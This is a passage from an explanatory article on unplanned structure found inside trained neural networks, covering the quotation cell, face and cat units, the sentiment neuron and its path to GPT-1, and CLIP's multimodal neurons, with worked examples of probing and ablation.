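# Structure found by accident inside trained neural networks: sentiment units, multimodal neurons, activation outliers and induction heads

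## What does it mean to find structure in a network by accident?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. A training procedure sets the weights, and nobody decides in advance what the parts between input and output will do. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what those parts do after training. Several of its best-known findings concern structure that nobody planned. A model that generated product reviews contained a single unit whose value tracked whether the review was favourable. In the image model CLIP, researchers found units that responded both to a photograph of a person and to the person's written name. Attempts to compress language models failed because of a few enormous internal values. A bump in a training curve appeared when induction heads formed. These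 are components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it.

People often call such finds accidents, but the word covers several different things. Telling them apart takes some background on how training forms a network's parts and how researchers examine them.

### How training produces the parts

Training starts with random weights and adjusts them to reduce a single score, called the loss. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained small language models on *War and Peace*, about 3.3 million characters of text with 87 distinct symbols. After each character, the network assigns a probability to every possible next one. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the character that came next, so it is near zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong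 one. Spreading the probability evenly over all 87 symbols would give a loss of 4.47 per character. The best network reached 1.077 on text it had not seen, roughly the loss from giving the correct character a probability of one third every time.

A procedure called gradient descent works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. People choose the layout of the network, the data and the objective (the quantity that training tries to improve), but gradient descent sets the weights. If keeping track of an open quotation mark lowers the loss, this process can produce weights that keep track of it, even though the loss has no term for spelling or quotation marks and nobody wrote code for the purpose.

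This is why the people who build a network have to investigate it as outsiders would. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the AI company Anthropic described the strategies its models learn as inscrutable to their developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likes his co-founder Chris Olah's saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

### Units, the residual stream and attention heads

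The smallest part that researchers usually study is the unit, or neuron. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), a set of course notes, works through a toy layer that receives three numbers, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. One unit has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results to get 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. A last step changes negative totals to zero and leaves positive ones alone, so the unit's final value, called its activation, is 0.67 after rounding. Two other units in the layer have different weights, and their activations are 1.57 and 0. These three activations are the layer's internal state for this input. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the network computes a new internal state for every input. Image networks apply the same unit at each place in the picture, which produces a map of activations.

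Today's language models use a design called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and whatever the layers so far have added. It has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. In the paper's simplified account, which leaves out a rescaling step, no coordinate is special. If you rotated the whole space and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the output would stay the same.

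Two kinds of layer add to the stream. One, the feedforward layer, treats each token separately and holds units like the ones above, typically four times as many as the stream has coordinates. *Formulation* (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024) describes each unit as a pattern detector with a fixed output vector attached. The stronger the match, the more of that vector the layer adds to the stream.

An attention layer consists of attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head processing the third token of a sentence might give the first three tokens the weights 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, which sum to one. It extracts information from each token's vector, mixes it in those proportions and adds the result to the third token's vector. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head gets its information is separate from what information it moves. One pair of matrices computes the weights by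 comparing the tokens' vectors, and another pair determines the content.

### How researchers find out what a unit does

Suppose the three toy units are in a photograph classifier that outputs "ski resort" whenever unit 1 plus twice unit 2 is more than 3. The first row below uses the values just worked out, and the other rows use invented values.

| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 |
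|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ski slope | 0.67 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 3.81 |
| Snowy street | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.10 | 2.70 |
| Beach | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.10 |
| Kitchen | 0.20 | 0.00 | 1.40 | 0.20 |

The cheapest method is to sort the inputs by a unit's value and look at the top of the list. For unit 2 the top-activating examples are the ski slope and the snowy street, so a reasonable first guess is "snow". (A variant, which Feucht and Bau trace to Dumitru Erhan in 2009, uses optimization to construct an artificial image that drives the unit as high as possible.)

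A researcher can test the guess with a probe, a simple classifier fitted to predict a feature from the network's internal state. The rule "snow if unit 2 exceeds 0.5" classifies all four photographs correctly. But so does the rule "indoors if unit 3 exceeds 0.5", even though unit 3 doesn't affect the ski-resort output. A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it.

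To find out whether the network uses a part, a researcher has to change that part. In an ablation, the researcher removes it, often by setting its value to zero. Setting unit 2 to zero lowers the ski slope's total from 3.81 to 0.67, and the network no longer outputs "ski resort". Setting unit 3 to zero changes nothing. The researcher can also replace a value with a chosen one. Setting unit 2 to 1.57 while the network processes the kitchen raises the total to 3.34, so the network outputs "ski resort" for the kitchen.

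Real networks behave much like the toy example, but less neatly. Feucht and Bau describe experiments from Bau's doctoral work in which removing a single "snow" unit from a scene classifier cut its accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%. In a network that generated pictures of churches, setting twenty "tree" units to zero removed more than half of the tree pixels. Forcing "door" units on made the network draw extra doors, but only in plausible places, and not in a patch of sky. A unit's effect therefore depends on the state of the rest of the network, which is a reason to be cautious about giving it a one-word name.

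### Three senses of "unplanned"

Someone who calls a structure an accident may mean that the training objective did not specify it. Such structure is *unrequested*. Nearly everything inside a trained network is unrequested, because the loss usually scores only the output, so this alone is unremarkable.

A stronger claim is that the structure was *unsought*, meaning that the researchers were not looking for it. This is much harder to check because it depends on what they intended, and researchers write their papers after the results are in. A paper that presents its result as the answer to an opening question may leave out a good deal of luck. Retellings for the public can make the opposite mistake and add luck that was never there.

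The structure may also have turned up as an *anomaly*, when something broke or looked odd in work with another purpose and the search for the cause led to it. Nobody was looking for the anomaly, but the search that follows is deliberate, so a single discovery can be partly accidental and partly planned.

A find can be unplanned in one of these senses and planned in another. Researchers can deliberately look for a structure that the training objective didn't specify. Conversely, an engineer might train a unit to detect snow, and a colleague looking for a fault in the compressed model might find the unit without knowing it was there. Three studies from before 2016 show why the distinction matters, since all of them found structure that the objective didn't specify, but none found it purely by chance.

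### Faces, lamps and quotation marks

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a network with a billion connections on unlabeled still frames from 10 million YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines for three days. The objective rewarded the network for reconstructing its input and penalized it for having many groups of units active at once. Nothing in the objective was specific to faces, but the researchers set out to learn whether a face detector could arise without labels. They took the idea from a conjecture in neuroscience that some brain cells respond only to one kind of object, or even to one person.

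The team then searched for a unit that detected faces. They tested every unit on 37,000 images, 13,026 of which showed faces, trying 20 thresholds for each unit and recording its best accuracy. The best unit scored 81.7%, compared with 64.8% for labelling every image "no face". Searching so many units will turn up some that score well by chance, but the best unit in the same network before training reached only 67.0%, so chance probably explains little of the gap. When the team removed images with detectable faces from the training data, the best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%, no better than a simple filter's. The network was not trained to detect faces, but the team found the face unit by deliberately searching for it, though its accuracy surprised them.

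After finding the face unit, Le and colleagues built test sets for cats and human bodies, which are common on YouTube, to see whether the network had learned those too. The best cat unit, which is the result the public remembers, scored 74.8%, against the same 64.8% for always answering no. Dean and Ng (2012), in *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.*, a post for Google's blog, reported that the team had expected the network to learn common objects and that the cat unit appeared "to our amusement". *With No Human Supervision, 16,000 Computers Learn to Recognize Cats*, in Smithsonian Magazine, quoted Dean's remark to *The New York Times* that the software "basically invented the concept of a cat". A unit that is wrong about a quarter of the time is weak support for that claim. The paper and the blog post establish that the team expected objects of some sort, but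 not whether somebody noticed the cats before or after building the test.

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) describes a network that learned to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or art gallery, without ever receiving a label for an object. The researchers showed paid online workers the 60 image regions that most strongly activated each unit. They asked the workers to name what the regions had in common, in their own words, and to mark any that did not fit. Of the 256 units in the last layer of image maps, 141 detected objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different type of lamp. The researchers suggested that the other 115 might represent textures or parts of things.

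They also asked why the network detected these objects and not others. The number of units for an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appears in scenes, but at 0.84 with how often it is the most useful object for telling one scene from another. Beds help to identify bedrooms, so a bed detector is useful in a network trained to recognize bedrooms. This suggests that structure nobody requested need not be arbitrary, since the training objective favoured bed detectors even though it had no term for beds.

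Karpathy and colleagues found a quotation cell in a long short-term memory (LSTM) network that read text one character at a time and stored information in memory cells. At each step, a cell's new value is its old value times a "forget gate", plus some new material times an "input gate", where both gates are between 0 and 1. If the forget gate stays at 1 and the input gate at 0, the cell holds its value indefinitely. They coloured text according to each cell's value and found one cell that switched on inside quotations and another that counted down the length of a line. The colours show that the first cell's value follows the quotation marks, but it would take an ablation to show that the network relies on the cell to close them.

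This, too, was a planned search. Karpathy and colleagues remarked that anyone could write down weights for a quotation cell by hand, but that it was an open question whether training on real text would ever produce them. More curiously, the cell kept track of a quotation for about 230 characters, even though training passed its corrections back through at most 100 and so could not directly reward a longer memory. They suggest that such cells form on shorter quotations and then carry over to longer ones. The gates make that plausible. If a cell keeps its value for 90 characters because nothing disturbs it, it can keep it past 100 for the same reason.

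## How did a model that predicts the next character come to track sentiment?

Two years after Karpathy and colleagues described their quotation cell, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) described a larger network of the same family, trained to predict the next character of Amazon product reviews. One of its units took high values in favourable reviews and low values in unfavourable ones. The three researchers, all at OpenAI, thought this was in many ways "just a scaled up example of the same phenomena".

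### Why they trained on reviews

Researchers usually built a sentiment classifier by paying people to label sentences as positive or negative, then training a network on the labels. Because labels are expensive and unlabelled text is plentiful, they wanted a network that would learn a good representation (an internal state useful for many tasks) from raw text, so that a few labels would be enough to train the classifier. One well-known attempt, skip-thought vectors, trained a network to predict the sentences before and after a given sentence, but classifiers trained directly on labels still did better.

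Radford and colleagues suspected that its training text limited the skip-thought network, which had learned from books but was tested on tasks such as judging reviews of consumer goods. They also suspected that existing networks were too small to capture more than the gist of a sentence. To test this, they picked sentiment as the target and chose a very large body of text that resembled the test material. It contained over 82 million Amazon reviews from May 1996 to July 2014, about 38 billion bytes (a byte is one character in ordinary English text). They were less sure about the training objective, and wrote that it was "not immediately clear" whether a task as low-level as predicting the next character would produce high-level representations.

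The network was a multiplicative LSTM, an LSTM variant in which the incoming character changes how the network carries its old state forward. In small trials it learned faster than a standard LSTM. The full version had a single layer of 4,096 units. It processed the reviews once, in 256-byte segments, and kept its state from one segment to the next. Training took a million weight updates and about a month on four graphics processors (GPUs).

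The trained network reached a loss of 1.12 bits per byte, which is the same kind of loss as before but with logarithms to base 2. A network would get this loss by giving the correct byte a probability of 0.46 every time. Spreading the probability evenly over all 256 possible bytes would give a loss of 8 bits per byte.

### How a penalty on weights led to a single unit

The network updates its 4,096 values after every byte, and these values have to carry forward whatever in the text so far helps predict the rest. To get a representation of a review, the researchers first replaced line breaks with spaces, because a line break marked the end of a review in the training data and could have made the network reset its state. They then set the state to zero, ran the network over the text and took the values after the last byte.

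They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple kind of probe. It gives each unit's value *h* a weight *w*, adds the products and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability that the review is positive:

*z* = *b* + *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*₄₀₉₆*h*₄₀₉₆

*p*(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Only *b* and the *w*'s change during this fit. The network itself stays as it was.

With 4,096 weights and a handful of labelled sentences, a regression can fit its examples perfectly by relying on coincidences. The standard remedy is to add a penalty for large weights. An L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, and an L1 penalty to the sum of their absolute values. The choice between them has a large effect on the solution. Suppose unit A carries the sentiment signal at full strength and unit B at half strength, and the weights must satisfy *w*A + 0.5*w*B = 2. The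 regression could put all the weight on A or split it between A and B.

| Solution | Weight on A | Weight on B | L2 penalty | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 2.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Shared | 1.6 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

An L2 penalty favours spreading weight across several units, while an L1 penalty favours putting it on one. With thousands of units, an L1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero and leaves the few that improve the fit by more than they add to the penalty.

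Radford and colleagues were following an earlier evaluation procedure that used L2 regularization, but they switched to L1 for text classification because it worked better when labelled examples were very scarce. L1 has an advantage when most of the inputs to a regression are irrelevant, so its success hinted that most of the 4,096 units had little to do with sentiment. OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), says the team noticed that the regression "used surprisingly few of the learned units". When they compared how much each unit contributed on several datasets, they found one that corresponded directly to sentiment.

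The L1 penalty discards unit B in the example even though it also carries sentiment, so a sparse solution doesn't prove that only one unit carries the signal. The researchers therefore tested the sentiment unit by itself on IMDB, a collection of full-length movie reviews. They took its value at the end of each review and fitted a threshold to separate positive reviews from negative ones. This classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for the regression on all 4,096 units. A histogram of the unit's final values had two well-separated peaks, one for each kind of review.

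Radford and colleagues took the gap of 0.58 points to suggest that the unit held almost all the sentiment information the network retained. The comparison supports only the slightly weaker claim that the other units add very little once you have this one, since they might hold copies of the same information. Checking for copies would require fitting a regression to the other 4,095 units, and the paper reports no such result, though later researchers tested the unit's importance more directly. A second network, described in the version of *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* submitted to the ICLR 2018 conference, also had a unit that scored 92.42%, so the first was not a quirk of one training run.

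The researchers also coloured each character in a review by the unit's value. The value changed sharply at words like "best" and "horrendous", but it also changed at the ends of sentences. OpenAI pointed out that in "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the value dropped after "lost" and dropped further at the end of the sentence, though "in the film" expresses no opinion. A running count of good and bad words would not have dropped the second time. The paper's six examples came from a set of 100 high-contrast reviews, so the pattern is probably less clear in a typical review.

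### Strong on reviews, ordinary elsewhere

On the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of labelled sentences from movie reviews, the regression on the full state scored 91.8%. The previous best was 90.2%, from a combination of 30 models. The regression matched one well-known supervised network with 11 labelled sentences and the 30-model combination with 232, although both had trained on 6,920. This makes sense if one unit carries most of the signal, because the labels are then needed only to identify the unit and set the threshold.

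The other results in the paper were uneven. The right-hand column gives the best competing score that Radford and colleagues list.

| Test | Material | 2017 network | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Movie-review sentences | 91.8% | 90.2% |
| MR | Movie-review sentences | 86.9% | 83.1% |
| CR | Product-review sentences | 91.4% | 86.3% |
| IMDB | Whole movie reviews | 92.88% | 94.09% |
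| Yelp | Whole reviews of businesses | 95.22% | 95.64% |
| SUBJ (subjective or objective?) | Sentences | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| MPQA (polarity of opinion) | Short texts | 88.5% | 93.3% |
| Microsoft Paraphrase Corpus | Pairs of sentences | 75.0% | 77.4% |
| SICK (similarity of meaning) | Descriptions of images and videos | 0.792 (correlation) | 0.868 |

The network beat other methods only on single sentences from reviews. The product-review test almost certainly overlapped with its training data, as the researchers noted, so that score should count for less. On SICK, which contains sentences such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish", it did worse than the skip-thought vectors it was supposed to improve on (0.792 against 0.858). Even on movie reviews, it fell slightly short at assigning fine grades of sentiment (52.9% against 53.6%), which the researchers called confusing.

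The Yelp result is the most informative of the failures. Yelp supplied 598,000 labelled reviews, many more than any other test, but accuracy levelled off after about ten of them. Increasing the number of labels ten-thousandfold added little more than one percentage point. The network was less accurate than a linear classifier that used the 500,000 most common words and short phrases. Radford and colleagues suggested that Yelp reviewers care about hospitality, location and atmosphere, which hardly come up in product reviews. They also suggested that the network's final state mostly reflects the last few sentences of a long document, and that a linear classifier trained on a fixed representation eventually stops improving, however many labels it gets. The last explanation fits the single unit well, because ten reviews are enough to place one threshold roughly and more labels can only refine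 it.

### Setting the unit by hand

All these scores come from probes, so they don't show whether the network itself uses the unit. Because the network predicts the next character, it can also write reviews by sampling a character from its predicted probabilities, taking that character as input and repeating. Radford and colleagues fixed the sentiment unit at 1 or −1 for every step and let the rest of the network run as usual.

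With the sentiment unit set to 1, the network wrote things like "Best hammock ever!", while at −1 it wrote that a package had arrived blank and without a barcode, "A waste of time and money." So the unit affects what the network writes as well as reflecting what it has read.

All the negative samples contained negative sentences, but some contained positive ones too. One opened with "Great little item" before complaining about how hard it was to attach to a crib. Another began "great product but no seller" and went on to call the product broken. A third praised the look and fit of a cover and ended "Very disappointed". The ICLR version of the paper suggests that this reflects the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. Another possibility is that other parts of the state, which the experiment didn't fix, also influence the tone. The paper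 doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. It prints five samples for each setting and doesn't report how often the text matched the setting, so the experiment shows that the unit has an effect but doesn't measure how large it is.

### Why predicting characters rewards tracking sentiment

Radford and colleagues called it an open question why the network had learned sentiment so cleanly. Their best guess was that sentiment helps the network predict the next character because it is an important part of a review.

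Tracking sentiment can help a network predict text. Suppose a reviewer is about to write either "great" or "awful", and that the choice is "great" in 90% of favourable reviews and 10% of unfavourable ones. If half of all reviews are favourable and the network has not tracked the tone so far, the best it can do is give each word a probability of 50%, for an average loss of 1 bit. If it has tracked the tone, it can predict 90% and 10%, and the average loss falls to 0.47 bits. A review that starts out negative usually stays negative, so a network that stores the tone once can use it for many predictions, and gradient descent will favour weights that store it.

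The gain is small, though. If a choice like this came up once every 100 characters, tracking the tone would save about 0.005 bits per byte, roughly half a percent of the network's final loss. Learning to spell reduces the loss far more, so you would expect a network to track sentiment only once it has capacity left after learning the easier regularities. This agrees with the paper's abstract, which says such features appear given sufficient capacity, data and computing time. However, the paper doesn't compare the sentiment units of larger and smaller networks.

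None of this explains why the information collects in one unit. Radford and colleagues pointed to the LSTM's gates, which act on each memory cell separately. One forget gate can preserve a value stored in a single cell, but preserving a value spread over 500 cells would take 500 gates acting together. A transformer's residual stream has no such gates and, in the simplified account given earlier, no special coordinates, so there is less reason to expect a single sentiment unit there, and researchers later looked for sentiment along a direction instead.

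### What was a surprise and what was not

Like almost everything else inside the network, the sentiment unit was not specified by the team, but its discovery was only partly accidental. The team hoped to find a representation of sentiment somewhere in the network's state and chose the training text for that purpose. They were not looking for a single unit that held nearly all of it, and began to search deliberately only after noticing a small anomaly, a regression that ignored most of its inputs.

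OpenAI claims a little more surprise than this in its post. The team writes that it was "very surprised" both that the network had learned an interpretable feature and that predicting characters had led it to the concept of sentiment. The researchers had set out to learn sentiment this way, but they could hope the experiment would work and still be surprised when it did. They also call the dataset "carefully-chosen" and describe the project as a test of whether good representations could arise as a side effect of language modelling. Scientists sometimes tidy up their motives after the fact, but the team had to choose the reviews before the month of training, which makes the stated motive easier to believe.

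Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, recalled in 2023 that the company had let Radford "do whatever he wanted" with language while his colleagues investigated "serious projects", according to IoT World Today's *The Story Behind ChatGPT* (2023). In Brockman's account, the "really interesting result" was that a model trained on Amazon reviews had learned a state-of-the-art sentiment classifier. The anecdote suggests that OpenAI's leaders did not expect much from the project, but it doesn't show that Radford found the classifier by accident.

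### From the sentiment unit to GPT-1

OpenAI first tried to improve accuracy with the same method. In the December 2017 post *Block Sparse GPU Kernels*, Radford and two colleagues repeated the sentiment experiment with LSTMs in which most connections between units were missing. For the same number of weights, such a network can be about five times as wide, with almost 20,000 units. Its error on IMDB was 5.01%, compared with the previous record of 5.91%. The post doesn't describe what individual units did. In *Large Scale Language Modeling* (2018), another team trained an 8,192-unit multiplicative LSTM on Amazon reviews and reached 93.8% on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, two points above the original 2017 result.

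GPT-1 kept the objective but changed nearly every other part of the method. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018), replaced the LSTM with a 12-layer transformer that predicted tokens. Instead of reading a fixed internal state, they fine-tuned the network, training all its weights further on labelled examples of each task. They also replaced the reviews with more than 7,000 unpublished books, although the 2017 paper had called it unrealistic to expect a model trained on books, mostly romance and fantasy, to encode the exact sentiment of a review. *The Research Path to GPT-4, Part 1*, a commentary that nicknames the 2017 model "GPT-0", counts matching the training text to the task as one of its two pivotal lessons. GPT-1 instead relied on fine-tuning to adapt the network to each task.

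GPT-1 did worse on sentiment than the sparse LSTM trained on reviews, scoring 91.3% on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank compared with the LSTM's 93.2%. But GPT-1 set new records on 9 of 12 tasks, including answering exam questions and choosing the right ending for a story, which the LSTM could not have done well.

OpenAI's post on GPT-1 says the company developed the approach "following our sentiment neuron work", from which it had concluded that unlabelled text can yield "surprisingly discriminative features when trained on enough data", meaning features useful for classification. The same post credits an earlier paper, *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, with introducing the approach of pre-training on unlabelled text and then fine-tuning, and describes GPT-1 as an extension of a more recent system, ULMFiT. The GPT-1 paper cites the work on sparse networks but not the 2017 sentiment paper,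 and its analysis doesn't examine single units. Instead, the researchers used the network's predictions to test what it had learned about sentiment before fine-tuning. They added the word "very" to the end of a movie-review sentence and checked whether the network then gave a higher probability to "positive" or to "negative". The more probable word was correct about 80% of the time.

The unit is more prominent in Ilya Sutskever's recollections. Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and co-wrote both papers, discussed them with NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in a talk that NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) dates to the day after GPT-4's launch. According to the transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he had believed since OpenAI's early days that a network that compressed its data well enough would have to discover the structure behind it. Prediction is closely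 linked to compression, and a network with a loss of 1.12 bits per byte could be used to compress reviews to about a seventh of their original size. Sutskever saw the sentiment neuron as validating his belief. He called the work "the precursor to GPT-1" and said that it "influenced our thinking a lot". When the transformer appeared, the team saw at once that it was the better design.

Sutskever was looking back over six years, after GPT-4 had succeeded, so the 2018 post is better evidence of what the team thought at the time. The two accounts are compatible if the unit served mainly as a persuasive demonstration. A single number that rises and falls with a reviewer's opinion makes it easy to see that predicting characters can teach a network something about meaning. But GPT-1's method doesn't depend on where the network stores that knowledge, and OpenAI would have had the same 91.8% to build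 on if sentiment had been spread across all 4,096 units.

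## What did researchers find when they looked inside CLIP?

In January 2021, OpenAI announced CLIP, an image model developed by Alec Radford, who had also led the work on the sentiment unit. Two months later, a team at OpenAI described units in CLIP that responded to a person or an idea whether it appeared in a picture as a photograph, a drawing or a written word. The team called them multimodal neurons.

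### How CLIP learns to match images with captions

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining) consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, which turn their inputs into vectors of the same length. OpenAI trained the networks together on pairs of images and accompanying text from the internet. At each training step, CLIP scores every combination of image and caption in a batch by how closely their vectors point in the same direction. The loss is low when each image scores much higher with its own caption than with the others.

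Suppose a batch has three pairs, and a photograph of a spider scores 4 with its own caption and 2 and 1 with the other two. CLIP turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total, which gives about 84%, 11% and 4%. The loss for this photograph is the negative logarithm of 0.84, or 0.17. If all three scores were equal, the right caption would get a probability of one third and the loss would be 1.10. CLIP does the same for each caption across the three images, and gradient descent adjusts both networks to lower the average loss.

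This loss has no term for spiders, celebrities or moods, but captions often mention them. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), which described the units, Goh, Olah and colleagues pointed out that captioning photographs from a stadium requires recognizing the sport, and sometimes the players. Lettering in an image also helps. The caption of a film poster often repeats the title, so gradient descent should favour weights that let the image network read it.

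After training, CLIP can sort pictures into categories it has no labelled examples of, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the one that CLIP scores as the best match for the picture.

### How the team examined the units

Goh and colleagues studied the image side of four CLIP models. They focused on the last layer of image maps, mostly in a mid-sized model called RN50x4, where that layer has about 2,560 units. They avoided the largest models because one of their main methods worked badly there, and they could not tell why.

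The researchers began with the images that activated each unit most, which they called dataset examples. They also rendered English words as pictures and looked for those that gave the unit its highest values. Feature visualization, which constructs an image by repeatedly adjusting its pixels to raise the unit's value, failed on the largest models.

Feature visualization has trouble with a unit that responds to several kinds of picture. It often blends them into nonsense or shows only one. The team therefore developed faceted feature visualization, which steers the image towards a chosen theme, such as faces, logos or text. They first trained a linear probe on a lower layer to distinguish pictures of the theme from ordinary ones, and then searched for an image *x* that maximized

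*f*(*g*(*x*)) + *w* · (*g*(*x*) ⊙ ∇*f*(*g*(*x*)))

Here *g*(*x*) is the lower layer's internal state, *f* computes the unit's value from that state, and *w* is the probe's weights. The first term is ordinary feature visualization. The second rewards activity that the probe associates with the theme, but it multiplies each value in the lower layer by its effect on the unit (the gradient ∇*f*), so activity that doesn't influence the unit adds nothing. The face theme produced a smile for one emotion unit and wide-eyed shock for another. Since the researchers chose the theme, a face in these images is not evidence that the unit prefers faces.

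They sorted the units into families by hand. The table gives a selection; others covered religions, brands, holidays and art styles.

| Family | What the units respond to |
|---|---|
| People | Photographs, caricatures, written names, associated symbols |
| Regions | Place names, architecture, wildlife, the right part of an unlabelled map |
| Emotions | Facial expressions, body language, words such as "joy" |
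| Fictional universes | Characters and scenes from *Star Wars*, for example |
| Colours | Yellow things, but also the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon" |
| Time | A season, a year or a whole era |
| Typography | Fragments of spelling, such as "-ing" |

In a sample of 50 units, the team judged 76% to be interpretable. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things that each made sense separately, and the team could not make sense of the remaining 6%. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable units could be anywhere from 64% to 88%. The judges were also the people who had found the units. Goh told Fortune (2021) that the work was "maybe evidence" that neural networks are less incomprehensible than people think.

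Chance in training also affects which concepts get a unit. Every model the team examined had an Australia unit, but some had no unit for the United Kingdom, apparently because a Europe unit covered it. Donald Trump was the only person with a unit in every model. OpenAI had collected the data in 2019, and the team suspected that 2016 data would have produced a Hillary Clinton unit.

### Spider-Man and Donald Trump

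Unit 244 in RN50x4 takes high values for photographs of real spiders and of Spider-Man in costume. It also responds to comic-book drawings, spider-themed icons and a picture of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues contrast it with a unit from Inception v1, an older image classifier, that detects people's faces in photographs but responds little to drawn faces or to text.

The images that activate a unit most strongly don't show how it responds to other images, so for a few units the team divided the full range of activations into equal steps and sampled the same number of images from each. A person then sorted the images into categories without seeing the activations. The team had to search through millions of images to find enough for the most extreme steps.

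For the Trump unit, the researchers labelled about 650 images. Among images that activated the unit more than 30 standard deviations above zero, more than 90% related to Trump. These included effigies, caricatures and campaign slogans as well as photographs. The unit responded more weakly to close associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Its most negative values came from images of musicians such as Eminem, the video game *Fortnite*, Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags. Because only four of the labelled images concerned black or gay rights, the team also tested the top ten image search results for each topic. These gave negative values too, mostly three to six standard deviations below zero.

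The labelling shows that a very high value nearly always means Trump, but not that every picture of Trump produces one. The vast majority of images give values near zero, and the sample would not reveal a few pictures of Trump among them. To check for this, the team searched for photographs of eleven public figures speaking at a microphone and compared the typical response to each person. The values roughly matched how closely the researchers themselves associated each person with Trump.

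The same procedure gave a less expected result for the unit most strongly associated with the word "Ghana". Its highest values came from flags, country names and other national symbols, but at medium values, which are far more common, the images seemed to be mostly about ethnicity. A researcher who looked only at the top examples would have called it a country detector and missed most of what it responds to.

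### Building emotions from sums of units

English has many more words for emotions than the image side of CLIP has emotion units. To find out how CLIP represents the rest, Goh and colleagues used a simplified formula for the score between an image and a caption:

score = *x*ᵀ*W**y* / (‖*x*‖ ‖*y*‖)

The vector *x* holds the values of the image units, *y* represents the caption, and *W* is a fixed matrix. For any given caption, *W**y* is a list of weights, one for each image unit. The team computed this list for sentences such as "I am feeling jealous" and used a sparse regression, similar to the one that exposed the sentiment unit, to find the few units that best set each emotion apart. They got sums like these:

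- jealous = success + grumpy
- bored = relaxed + grumpy
- intimate = soft smile + heart − sick
- surprised = celebration + shock

The sums make the network look simpler than it is, because the researchers removed some units by hand, mainly ones that responded to fragments of text. To check the sums, they gave CLIP a blank image, artificially raised the activation of the top unit for an emotion, and confirmed that the score for the emotion's name went up.

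Some of the sums were disturbing. "Accepted" included an LGBT unit, "confident" included one for overweight people, and "pressured" included one for Asian culture. OpenAI also reported a Middle East unit associated with terrorism and a unit that responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. CLIP learned these associations from pictures and captions, the same way it learned about Spider-Man, and the loss did not distinguish between them.

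### The Halle Berry neuron

The paper opens with a comparison to the brain. In a 2005 *Nature* paper, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues described recordings of single neurons, made with electrodes implanted in the medial temporal lobes of people with epilepsy. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to sketches of her and to her written name, but not to other names. The brain recordings also included neurons for Bill Clinton and *Star Wars*, and Goh and colleagues found similar units in CLIP for Trump and *Star Wars*. CLIP had no unit for Jennifer Aniston, another celebrity from the 2005 study, but its unit for the television series *Friends* responded to her.

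The neurons are alike only in what they respond to, and even that likeness is limited. Many neuroscientists use the term "grandmother neuron" for a hypothetical cell that responds very specifically to one person. CLIP's units are less specific. The Barack Obama unit also responds to Michelle Obama, and a unit for morning responds to breakfast. The researchers compared them to the topics that language models learn from words, and avoided the label "concept neurons" because it might encourage people to read too much into them.

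CLIP also recognizes most people through a combination of units rather than a single dedicated one. The OpenAI team noticed that CLIP could often tell that one of their photographs was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood, but they never found a San Francisco unit. They suggested that the information might lie along a direction in the space of unit activations, a possibility that later work explored.

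CLIP's image units are also multimodal in a weaker sense than this comparison might suggest. A photograph and a written name both reach the image network as pixels, so its units respond to two kinds of picture. Giving the name to CLIP's text network would be closer to hearing it, but OpenAI trained that network to agree with the image network, so agreement between the two is expected.

### Who saw the units first, and what surprised them

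According to the paper's statement of author contributions, Radford was the first to observe that CLIP was learning to read. Gabriel Goh, who led the research, discovered the multimodal neurons. He and Michael Petrov, who had written the code for collecting dataset examples, came across the original Spider-Man unit in those examples. The statement has no dates, so we can't tell from it whether Radford's observation came before theirs.

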